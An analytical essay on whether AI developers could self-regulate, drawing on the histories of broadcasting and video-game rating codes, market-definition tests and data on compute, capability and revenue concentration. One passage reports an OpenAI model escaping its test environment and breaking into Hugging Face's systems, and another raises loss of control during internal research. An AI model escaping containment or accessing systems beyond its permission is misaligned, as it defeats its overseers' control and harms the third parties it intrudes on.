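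In 1979 the Department of Justice sued over the advertising rules, arguing that stations pushed up the price of advertising time by jointly limiting it. In March 1982 a judge ruled without a full trial that one of the rules was illegal. That rule barred commercials shorter than a minute from advertising two unrelated products, so a company with two small products had to buy more time than it wanted. The association settled, gave up its advertising limits and in January 1983 dissolved the whole code, including the programme standards, which the suit had not challenged.

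Cable television spread too late to have caused the code's collapse, since only about one American home in five had it in 1980. But cable channels needed no broadcasting licence and had never joined the code, and HBO showed films uncut, so broadcasters had a growing commercial reason not to want the old rules back. Cable had a clearer effect on what came next. In 1990 Congress gave the industry a three-year antitrust exemption so that it could agree on limits to violence. This removed the legal obstacle, yet the networks produced only some general guidelines. By then more than half of homes had cable, and a network that cut its violent programmes risked losing viewers to channels that kept theirs. A set of age ratings introduced in 1997 did last. It covered cable too, and came after Congress had required new televisions to include a device for blocking rated programmes.

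New entry thus explains almost nothing about the end of the television code and a fair amount about why no comparable code replaced it.

### Video games

Far more new producers have entered the video-game industry than any of these industries, and its rating system is still running. Publishers founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, after Senate hearings about violent games. Before a game goes on sale, its publisher submits a description and footage of the most extreme content, and the board assigns an age rating. The board can fine a publisher that hides content from it.

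Thousands of developers have entered since then, but few could sell a boxed console game without a rating from the board, because Sony, Nintendo and Microsoft decide which games run on their machines and require one. The three companies and most big retailers also refuse games rated Adults Only, so that rating, officially advice to parents, works as a ban. In 2007 the board gave it to "Manhunt 2", a game about murder. Sony and Nintendo would not allow the game on their consoles, and the publisher toned it down until it qualified for the next lower rating, Mature.

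Console makers had commercial reasons for controlling which games ran on their machines. In the early 1980s anyone could make cartridges for Atari's console, and a flood of bad games helped ruin the American market. Nintendo then put a chip in its console that locked out unlicensed cartridges. Persuading retailers to enforce the ratings took longer. When the Federal Trade Commission sent unaccompanied teenagers to buy games rated Mature in 2000, 85 percent succeeded, compared with 13 percent in its 2013 results.

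The board also survived a 2011 free-speech ruling, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors. The ruling made it much less likely that a legislature would step in if the industry's own system failed, but the console makers kept requiring ratings. This is some evidence that the free-speech ruling of 1952 would not have undone the film code if the studios had kept their cinemas.

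However, ratings are easier to sustain than prohibitions. The film industry's ratings have lasted since 1968, even with many independent producers. The ESRB lets most violent games through with a label, and it must have lasted partly because it requires little of publishers. "Manhunt 2" is a better test of its gatekeepers because the publisher had to change the game.

Online stores have weakened the ESRB system on platforms that the console makers do not control. Steam, the largest shop for computer games, does not require an ESRB rating, and most of the thousands of games released there each year have none. Apple rates the games in its app store itself. Google uses an automated system, which the ESRB helped create, that gives developers a rating as soon as they fill in a questionnaire. This system can handle the number of new games, but it relies on developers' answers, with checks afterwards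 instead of a review beforehand.

Even there, payment companies had some power over content, because a store needs a way to take money even if it doesn't need a rating board. In July 2025 Steam removed a number of sexual games, and another store, itch.io, hid thousands of them from its search results, after campaigners complained to payment companies.

### What an AI code would need to control

Campbell (1999), in *Self-Regulation and the Media*, reviewed codes for media including broadcasting, films, comics and games, and concluded that self-regulation "rarely lives up to the claims made for it". She lists five factors that may decide the outcome: industry structure, the industry's incentives, the government's ability to regulate, measurable standards and public participation. In the histories above, concentration seems to have mattered mostly among the firms between producers and their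 customers. A code could hold among thousands of game developers because three companies made the consoles. Comics had only four publishers, but their code could still fail once there were ten thousand shops.

For AI, self-regulation therefore depends on whether anyone controls something that new entrants need, as well as on how few developers there are. If five developers control nothing that a sixth would need, they are in the position of the film studios after they sold their cinemas. They can keep their own agreement but can do little about a developer that enters by copying them or because costs have fallen. A larger number of developers might be manageable if they all depended on the same few suppliers.

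Such a supplier would have to control something that a developer cannot replace or do without, and be willing to withhold it. App stores and the companies that host models for business customers look most like the console makers. They could decline to carry a model that had not passed agreed tests, which would hurt a developer that depends on subscriptions. Their refusal would have little effect on a developer that publishes open-weight models, since users can get those without a store, and no effect on models used only internally. Covering these cases would require a check before the model exists, when the developer obtains computing power, so the natural gatekeepers are the suppliers of chips and cloud services.

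Whether gatekeepers are willing to refuse unapproved products is a separate problem. Cinema owners could show another film the same evening, and wholesalers had plenty of other comics to deliver, so they lost little business by refusing and avoided boycotts. A gatekeeper that also develops models has a further motive to refuse a rival's. The film studios' ownership of cinemas, for example, made the Production Code enforceable but also kept independent producers out of the best cinemas, and the government broke up the arrangement because of that exclusion.

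The comparison is weakest on the kind of harm involved. Any harm an offensive film does depends roughly on how many people see it. If cinemas accounting for 95 percent of admissions refused a film, the Code had achieved nearly all of its purpose, even if a few small cinemas showed it. The entertainment codes lasted for decades with gaps like this. But a model that can help someone attack a power grid may need only one user to cause serious harm. Stopping 95 percent of unapproved models could leave most of that risk in place, if the remaining 5 percent are as capable as the rest and people who want to misuse one know where to find it.

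A censor could also see everything in a film by watching it for two hours. Testers cannot examine a model so completely, because its behaviour depends on what users ask of it and developers sometimes discover new abilities after release. An AI gatekeeper could therefore refuse every model that failed its tests and still approve a dangerous one. If Breen's office approved an unsuitable film, cinemas could stop showing it the next day, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

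## Deciding which AI developers count as the market

Whether frontier AI has few developers depends on which companies are counted. In August 2026 the European Union's AI Office sent formal questions to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026). California's AI safety law covers only about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Neither the EU nor California was trying to identify the companies that an agreement on restraint would need, and competition authorities have yet another purpose.

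### The antitrust test and a version for hazards

Competition authorities usually define a market by how customers would respond to higher prices. The Department of Justice's *Market Definition* describes a common method, the hypothetical monopolist test. Officials imagine that one company controls a whole group of products. If that company could profitably impose a small but lasting price rise, often 5 percent, the group is a market. If the rise would drive away too many customers, the group is too narrow, and officials add the products those customers would switch to.

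Suppose subscribers to a group of chatbots each pay $20 a month and cost $8 to serve. A monopolist that owned all the chatbots would earn $12 a month from each subscriber. Raising the price to $21 would increase its total profit unless more than 7.7 percent of subscribers left. If only 3 percent would leave, the chatbots are a market of their own, but if 20 percent would go back to search engines, the market has to include those too.

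The test covers only customers' choices. Officials wait until a later stage to consider how other suppliers would respond. A Department of Justice paper quotes the 1982 version of the test, which assumed "the absence of new entry". The economist Morris Adelman had proposed a broader test in 1959, based on whether new supply would come in and undo the effect if the sellers in a supposed market raised their prices or cut their output.

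Collective restraint needs a test like Adelman's, because developers that hold back a model are cutting the supply of something dangerous. Suppose a group of developers agrees to build nothing above a hazard threshold for a period T. The group is too narrow if an outsider could supply the same hazard within that period. Add that outsider and check again, until nobody outside the group could do it. If tᵢ is the time that developer i needs to cross the threshold, the developers that matter are all those for which

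tᵢ ≤ T.

This condition does not depend on sales, so a company that only resells someone else's model does not count, even if it earns a third of all chatbot revenue.

AI companies already use a similar test for another purpose. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The rationale is that caution achieves little once the hazard is available elsewhere. Williams and colleagues object that a company can rarely judge a competitor's capabilities or safeguards well enough to know whether it is. Anyone deciding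 which developers count as the market would have the same difficulty.

### Four possible boundaries

The market definition closest to ordinary antitrust practice includes the sellers of rival AI services. It can give odd results even as a measure of sales. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2024) reports that ChatGPT took 39 percent of spending on generative AI in 2023 and Microsoft's products took 30 percent. Both ran on OpenAI's models. Counting them as one developer instead of two sellers raises their contribution to the HHI from 2,421 points to 4,761. Vipra and Korinek also expected intense competition among models behind the frontier. This definition can include many companies that are far from a hazard threshold, because a customer who wants help with routine emails may find one of those models a good substitute for the best one.

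Legislators have mostly relied on training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must do extra testing and report incidents, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable. But in February 2026 the Commission gave low priority to writing the criteria for designation, according to an internal document described by Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, so the compute threshold remains the main test in practice. The Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, and providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions that month, according to Mätzler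 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts compute used for later fine-tuning toward this total and reserves the strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

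The tenfold difference between the thresholds greatly affects how many developers count. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models from twelve developers above the EU's threshold. It put only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, above California's, although it could not give figures for several others. (Brookings says no model had passed 10^26, which conflicts with Epoch's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3.) The twelve developers included Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, which few people would have considered less important to an agreement on AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba were left out because DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2.5 had used less compute.

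Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include failed training runs, or the compute another model used to generate training data. A developer close to the threshold has a reason to choose whichever method keeps it below. The threshold also includes too many companies as computing gets cheaper, because those well behind the frontier eventually cross it.

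Another option is to count every developer whose best model trails the leading one by no more than a set number of months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google announced a model with almost the same score on a broad knowledge test that December. During those nine months, a six-month cutoff would have counted only OpenAI, while a nine-month cutoff would have included Google. Nobody could have known at the time how far behind Google was, since observers can measure a lead only after a follower has closed it. The cutoff is even harder to apply when the leaders are close together. The AI Index (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that the leading models were nearly indistinguishable and that their developers were disclosing less.

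The right cutoff, measured in months behind the leader, also changes over time. A developer that stays nine months behind the leader crosses any hazard threshold nine months after the leader does. On the day the leader crosses, an agreement to wait three months needs to include only the developers up to three months behind. A year later, developers up to twelve months behind have also crossed, and a three-month cutoff would leave out most of them.

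The remaining option is to count the developers able to cross a particular hazard threshold, since these are the developers whose restraint is needed. However, it is hard to measure whether a model has crossed one. Williams and colleagues note that even Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed one of the company's thresholds, and released the model with the stronger protections anyway. Outsiders have much less information with which to predict whether a competitor will pass the threshold next year.

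| Boundary | Who falls inside | Main problem for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers of rival AI services | Companies to which customers would switch, including resellers | Omits models that nobody can buy and includes many harmless ones |
| Training compute | Developers of models above 10^25 operations (EU) or 10^26 (California) | Omits efficient developers and includes wasteful ones |
| Months behind the best model | The leader and its closest followers | The right number of months grows after the leader crosses the threshold |
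| Ability to cross a hazard threshold | Anyone who could supply the hazard while the restraint lasts | Hard to identify in advance |

California's legislators acknowledged that their boundary might need to change. The law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation.

### Developers that are hard to place

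Measures based on sales leave out unreleased models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, so for about half a year the most capable model that Vipra and Korinek list had no market share. Leaving them out can matter for safety. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huxiu reports that OpenAI had not intended to release the model.

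The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and Huxiu argues that this may exempt them from most of the Act's duties. However, a developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), and the Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a service it sells. California covers internal models more directly by requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from using their own models and send summaries to the state's emergency office, normally every three months.

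Firms that fine-tune open-weight models raise the opposite problem, because there could be thousands of them. The EU treats such a firm as a provider in its own right only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Both rules sensibly leave out a firm that adapts a model to answer questions about insurance, but they also leave out someone who removes the safeguards from a dangerous model, since fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training.

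If a published model is below the hazard threshold, a firm that fine-tunes it counts under the hazard test only if the fine-tuning could push the model over. If the model is already above the threshold, anyone who downloads it can supply the hazard, so a list of firms is no longer useful. An agreement would have to include the original developer before it publishes the model.

A state project may have no revenue, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A government laboratory that could cross the threshold in time would still pass the hazard test. But it is not a company and might have no authority to join an industry agreement, so more organisations may pass the test than can sign the agreement.

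Chip and cloud companies are potential gatekeepers, but this alone does not make them developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) distinguishes the companies that own AI chips from those that use them. If a cloud company rents all its chips to a developer, counting both as able to train a dangerous model would count the same chips twice. The cloud company should count as part of the market only if it could take back enough chips, assemble a research team and train such a model before the restraint ended. Some companies already have both roles. Nvidia and Huawei, for example, design chips, and each had trained a model on Epoch's list.

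### A hypothetical industry of ten developers

Suppose ten developers have 30, 25, 15, 10, 6, 5, 3, 3, 2 and 1 percent of AI sales. The HHI is 1,934, just above the level at which American authorities call a market highly concentrated. This year, the two largest developers and one of those with 3 percent could cross some hazard threshold. As techniques spread and costs fall, six developers could cross it next year and all ten the year after. Customers are happy with their suppliers, so the shares of sales and the HHI stay the same.

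| | This year | Next year | The year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers able to cross the threshold | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| HHI of sales | 1,934 | 1,934 | 1,934 |
| HHI if each able developer has an equal share | 3,333 | 1,667 | 1,000 |
| Chance that all of one developer's rivals keep an agreement | 81% | 59% | 39% |

The number of developers able to build a dangerous model more than triples, while the sales HHI stays the same. The third row gives each of these developers the same weight, because one dangerous model could cause harm whatever its maker's sales. By that measure, the industry goes from highly concentrated to fairly fragmented in two years. The last row uses the earlier example's assumption that each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word.

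The answer also depends on how long the restraint has to last. An agreement among the three developers able to cross the threshold this year would gain only a year, because three outsiders could cross it next year. A two-year delay would require six members, and a longer one would require all ten. It would therefore be reasonable to call this industry concentrated if the goal is a pause of a few months to fix a security flaw, but not if it is five years of restraint.

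Sales can also change without affecting the hazard. If the largest developer took 10 percentage points of market share from the second largest, the HHI would rise to 2,234, but the same three developers could still cross the threshold this year.

### Different harms need different boundaries

The hazard test works best for the misuse of released models, because an attacker can substitute one capable model for another. The boundary therefore has to cover everyone who could make a dangerous model available, including developers that have few customers or publish open weights. A developer can stay outside the boundary for as long as it keeps its model secure and private. However, Williams and colleagues point out that two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone, so one model is not always a complete substitute for another.

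If the concern is loss of control during internal research, the market should include any company or government laboratory that runs a sufficiently capable model, even if no outsider ever uses it. It should exclude companies that only resell access to other developers' models.

Accidents also differ from misuse because preventing an accident at one developer does not make an accident at another more likely. Suppose six developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of losing control of a model in a given year. The chance of at least one such accident is 11.4 percent. If three of them stop the dangerous research and the others carry on as before, it falls to 5.9 percent. Leaving three developers out of the agreement would be a serious gap, but the members' restraint would still remove about half of the risk. It might remove almost none of the risk from a determined attacker, who could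 use a model from a developer outside the agreement.

Some harms grow with the number of users. Williams and colleagues give the example of damage to users' mental health. If developers serving 80 percent of users introduced effective safeguards, they could prevent most of the harm even if dozens of small competitors did nothing, so shares of users would be a good guide to which developers matter. But users who disliked the safeguards might move to a chatbot without them, so the antitrust question of whether customers would switch is the right one to ask about this kind of harm.

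## How concentrated frontier AI development is

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the highest-scoring AI models, and five companies own most of the AI chips. By those measures, frontier AI is as concentrated as the argument for self-regulation requires. Other measures show much less concentration. The best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and companies outside the top three lead on some tests.

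### Computing power

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. It measured this in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which makes its figure easier to estimate. Epoch's ranges for Google and Meta are wide because it is less sure how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories and their other businesses.

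| Developer | H100 equivalents (millions) | 90 percent range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19.4% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16.3% |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10.0% |

Within this group, the four-firm ratio is 90 percent and the HHI is about 2,220, the same as for 4.5 firms of equal size. But any five firms have an HHI of at least 2,000, so the result mostly reflects Epoch's choice to start with five developers. If many small developers outside the group used 10 percent of the total, the HHI would fall to about 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. If they used as much as the five combined, it would fall to about 555.

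The five look much smaller when compared with all AI computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that chips equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025, depending on how long buyers took to install them. The five developers' 6.1 million would be 38 to 51 percent of that. Much of the rest probably ran less advanced language models, recommendation systems for advertising and social media, and models for images or biology. Even if the five made an agreement, they would not control this other computing power, and a new developer could rent some of it.

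Chip ownership is more concentrated than chip use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter, according to *Who owns the world's compute?*. If the other four split the remaining 46 percent equally, the five would contribute about 1,150 points to the HHI, and more if the split were unequal. The four-firm ratio is at least about 60 percent.

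Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the five big owners of AI chips. In early 2026 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Two of the three leading developers therefore depend on companies that could restrict their access to computing power, some of which are also direct competitors.

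The use of computing power may also be getting more concentrated. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the total and that their share grows by a third each year. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. If they split that share equally, their combined contribution to the HHI would rise from 200 points to 3,200 over the five years. Chipmakers would have trouble supplying such growth for long, so the illustration is more a reason to expect some consolidation than a forecast.

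### Capability

A four-firm ratio or an HHI requires shares of a total, so neither can be calculated from test scores. The gaps between developers' scores are more informative.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general ability in its Intelligence Index. In mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The score for Fable 5.2 comes from *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026), and the Chinese developers' scores date from late October.

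| Developer | Best score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 62 | 3 |
| Google | 60 | 5 |
| Moonshot AI | 46 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 33 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 32 | 33 |

Meta's best model scored no more than 50 in October, which places Meta somewhere between Google and the bottom of this table. On these figures, three developers lead, with a large gap between them and the rest.

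An older ranking, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), gives a different impression. On 7 June 2026 it listed the top model at 61.4, the third at 57.3 and the tenth at 53.6. Eight developers, including Alibaba, MiniMax, Xiaomi and xAI, had a model within ten points of the top score.

Much of the difference comes from the tests. Artificial Analysis revised them in June, and in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) it counted only two developers that had scored above 50 early that month, while the June ranking had at least eight. After another revision in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The new tests are harder, and most of the index now uses questions or answers that developers cannot see in advance. Weaker models may have looked better on the old tests because those tests were too easy or developers had prepared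 for them. Either way, changing the tests did not make the field more concentrated.

The leaders also differ by task. In October, six models from five companies led the nine tests. Moonshot came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the two coding tests, and Meta on a test of work with documents. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, a separate ranking, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot scored 1,866, 1,857 and 1,856, with margins of error of about 26 points. But on scientific research tasks, OpenAI's best model succeeded 63 percent of the time, Moonshot's 34 percent and DeepSeek's 13 percent. A developer well behind overall could therefore be close to a hazard threshold that depends on one skill, such as coding, but far from one that depends on scientific research.

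The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure, has the same three companies at the top. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led it in November, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Google closer to the lead than at any time since February. The gaps are small when measured in time. The record on the index rose from 150 in August 2025 to about 162.5 in June 2026, or roughly 1.2 points a month, according to Epoch AI. When GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 166, Anthropic's best model had 164, according to *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee). At 1.2 points a month, Anthropic was less than two months behind.

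### Revenue, users and tokens

In 2023 the generative AI market was highly concentrated by revenue, though it was worth only about $3 billion. OpenAI's models accounted for 69 percent of spending and Google's for 7 percent, according to Vipra and Korinek. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of at least 4,810, about the same as a market split equally between two firms.

OpenAI's market share has almost certainly fallen from 69 percent since then. Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. To keep a 69 percent share, OpenAI would have needed revenue of at least $100 billion a year, which is implausible because it is twice what the company planned to spend on computing power in 2026.

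Calculating a current HHI requires revenue figures for the other developers that cover the same dates and kinds of sales as Anthropic's. Epoch AI noted in May that recent revenue data for OpenAI was harder to find. Cloud companies also resell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so adding up every company's reported AI revenue could count some sales twice.

Many of OpenAI's about one billion users may also use Gemini or Claude. The developers' percentages of all users could then add up to more than 100, which would make an HHI meaningless. Counting each person only under their main chatbot, or using each developer's share of the total time people spend on chatbots, would avoid this.

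Another possible measure is tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. But counting tokens or tasks gives a cheap model used for routine work as much weight as an expensive one used for research. In October, Artificial Analysis paid $10.04 per task to run Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and $1.27 to run OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Suppose these two models made up the whole market and handled the same number of such tasks. Each company would have half the market by tasks, for an HHI of 5,000, but Anthropic would have 89 percent by spending, for an HHI of about 8,000.

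### Why a few developers pull ahead

Vipra and Korinek attribute concentration mainly to the cost of training. A developer pays this cost once, up front, and then serves each customer fairly cheaply. This creates an economy of scale. If training costs $1 billion, a company with 10 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 100 million has to recover only $10. There are also economies of scope, because a company can sell one model for copyediting, programming and health advice instead of building three.

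The number of developers that can survive without subsidies is then at most

the market's revenue after running costs ÷ the annual cost of staying at the frontier.

If customers pay $100 billion a year, $40 billion of it remains after running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion, the market can support four developers. It can support only two if revenue doubles while the cost of staying at the frontier triples, but six if revenue triples while that cost doubles. Rising training costs therefore concentrate the industry only if they outpace revenue, and Anthropic's growth in 2026 shows how fast revenue can rise.

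In INET's *Neural Network Effects*, which summarises Korinek and Vipra's later work for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the argument extends to three scarce inputs:

- Developers need enormous numbers of chips. In early 2024 Nvidia had an estimated 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Google is less dependent on Nvidia because it designs most of its own.
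- They are running short of good public text to train on, which helps companies that already hold large amounts of private data.
- Few people know how to build a frontier model, and companies bid up their pay.

A better model also attracts more users, whose conversations can help improve the next one, and people who have learned one system may not want to switch. Korinek and Vipra think these forces could concentrate the market even though AI models have weaker network effects than social media, which people join because their friends have. They also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer uses its best model to build the next one faster. If this effect became strong, one developer could pull far ahead, and its own decisions would matter more than an agreement among several developers.

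### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Vipra and Korinek cite estimates of $100 million for training GPT-4 and $630 million for Google's Gemini, released in December 2023. By their figures, the cost of training the most advanced models had grown about 3.1-fold a year for 15 years. At that rate, a single training run would cost about $19 billion in late 2026.

OpenAI's budget suggests this figure is too high. The company has committed about $50 billion to computing power in 2026. Roughly half of its computing power went to research and training in 2025, and in 2024 most of the computing power for research and training went to experiments rather than final training runs. If those proportions still hold, OpenAI's final training runs in 2026 will cost less than $12.5 billion combined. A single run might therefore cost a few billion dollars.

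For a new competitor, the more relevant figure is the roughly $25 billion that OpenAI would spend on research and training together, because a developer usually needs many experiments before it knows what to put into the final run. Copying an older model can be much cheaper because someone else has already done those experiments.

Data centres are a large part of the expense. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while the capacity it used grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. If capacity averaged 1.25 gigawatts, OpenAI paid about $13 billion per gigawatt for the year. Anthropic will pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site, though Epoch AI notes that this may include a large premium. These rents include the owner's profit, but renting spares the developer from paying for construction in advance. Renting let OpenAI and Anthropic grow so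 large without owning many chips, and it lowers the barrier for new developers with rich investors.

### Fierce price competition among a few firms

Having few producers does not guarantee high prices. In 2024, INET compared the market for AI models to Bertrand competition, a standard economic model in which firms with interchangeable products compete on price.

Suppose two developers have equally good models that cost $1 per task to run. Each sells 50 million tasks a month at $3, for a monthly profit of $100 million before training costs. If one cuts its price to $2.90, it takes all the customers and its profit rises to $190 million. The other then has to go lower, and the cuts continue until the price is close to $1, even with only two firms. At that price neither can recover its training costs, so they can keep selling at it only while investors cover the losses.

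The evidence from 2024 fits fairly well with the view that developers sell interchangeable models and compete on price. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating output by 92 percent since GPT-4's release, and some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models. Recent prices are more mixed. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20 percent below its predecessor in November, and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched that predecessor's score at about 15 percent of the cost per task. But in October, Claude Opus 5.5 cost eight times as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored only three points higher. Anthropic could not charge so much more if customers saw the two models as interchangeable.

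Strong price competition makes it more expensive for one developer to hold back a model alone. If older models earn little, much of a developer's profit comes from the period when its newest model is better than its competitors'. Suppose a developer expects to lead for seven weeks and earn an extra $200 million a week, or $1.4 billion in total. If it alone delays its model by three months, a competitor will probably release a better one first, and it may lose the whole amount. If all the leading developers delay by three months, their order stays the same and it still gets its seven weeks, only later. Because the lead changes so quickly, each leader has a strong reason not to delay alone but much less reason to refuse a joint delay.

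Price competition also weakens one way of enforcing an agreement. In Ivaldi and colleagues' analysis, the threat of a price war sustains cooperation, but firms have less to fear from a price war when prices are already close to cost. The price cuts are also modest evidence against the claim that a few firms coordinate easily, because in 2024 these developers did not appear to have even an unspoken understanding to keep prices high.

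### The leading group in 2023 and 2026

At the end of 2023, only OpenAI and Google were at the frontier. Their best models scored about 90 percent on a broad knowledge test, and no other developer in Vipra and Korinek's February 2024 table scored more than 81.2 percent. Mistral, Inflection, 01.AI, Anthropic and Alibaba came next.

Anthropic has since gone from sixth place to first. Mistral, Inflection and 01.AI have dropped out of the leading group. Alibaba remains some way behind it, and its best open-weight model scored 40 in Artificial Analysis' September 2026 results, when the leaders scored 53. The main newcomers among the challengers are Meta, xAI, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Companies found it much easier to match an old frontier than to reach the current one. According to INET, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4 by October 2024, but most of them never led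 the field.

Frontier models' leads have become shorter. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, and the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The leading model changed 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and a model typically led for about seven weeks, The Decoder reported.

Companies lose the lead less often than models do, because a developer's new model often beats its own previous one. Epoch AI's list of record-holders shows that eight models took the lead between August 2025 and June 2026, six of them from OpenAI. OpenAI led for all but 23 of the 306 days before Anthropic released the model that took the record in June. Google held the record for those 23 days before OpenAI took it back, and OpenAI's competitors were never far behind.

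The gap between first and third place has probably narrowed since 2023, as the AI Index also found for the leading models in 2025. It has not narrowed steadily. In early June 2026, Anthropic was nearly five points ahead of every other developer, but by mid-July the top three models came from three developers and were within three points of one another. The gap between the top three and the developers below them is harder to compare over time because the tests keep changing.

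Chip ownership, overall test scores and 2023 revenue support the premise that frontier AI has few firms, but shares of the world's computing power and results on several individual tests do not. Capability matters most for an agreement on restraint. Three firms lead in overall capability, but Moonshot's lead on a coding test shows that there could be more leaders for a particular hazard.

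## Whether copying and falling costs are widening the field

Building the world's best AI model costs more each year, while building one as good as last year's best costs less. The rising cost limits how many companies can work at the frontier, and the falling cost determines how many can reach a fixed level of capability, such as a hazard threshold, and how soon.

Fast followers, developers that reach a capability soon after the leader and usually more cheaply, gain most from falling costs. They can also copy from the leader, which American developers have accused several Chinese rivals of doing on a large scale.

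### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Most of the fall comes from algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in design, training methods or data that let a model perform equally well with less computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues examined language models released up to 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If it halves every h months, it falls each year by a factor of

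2^(12/h),

which is 2.8 for eight months, 5.3 for five and 1.8 for fourteen.

Hardware has improved more slowly than algorithms. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power a dollar buys was growing by about 30 percent a year. Combined with the central estimate for algorithms, this implies that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 3.7 a year, with a range of 2.4 to 6.9 reflecting the uncertainty about algorithms.

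These estimates largely predate the recent gains from post-training, the stage in which developers teach an already trained model to reason, use tools and follow instructions. They may also overstate how much small developers have gained. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the measured progress appears only in large training runs.

As an illustration, suppose that the cost of a fixed capability falls threefold a year and that the cost of the best model rises threefold a year:

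| Year | Building the best model | Matching the best model of year 0 | Matching the best model of two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | – |
| 1 | $3 billion | $333 million | – |
| 2 | $9 billion | $111 million | $111 million |
| 3 | $27 billion | $37 million | $333 million |
| 4 | $81 billion | $12 million | $1 billion |

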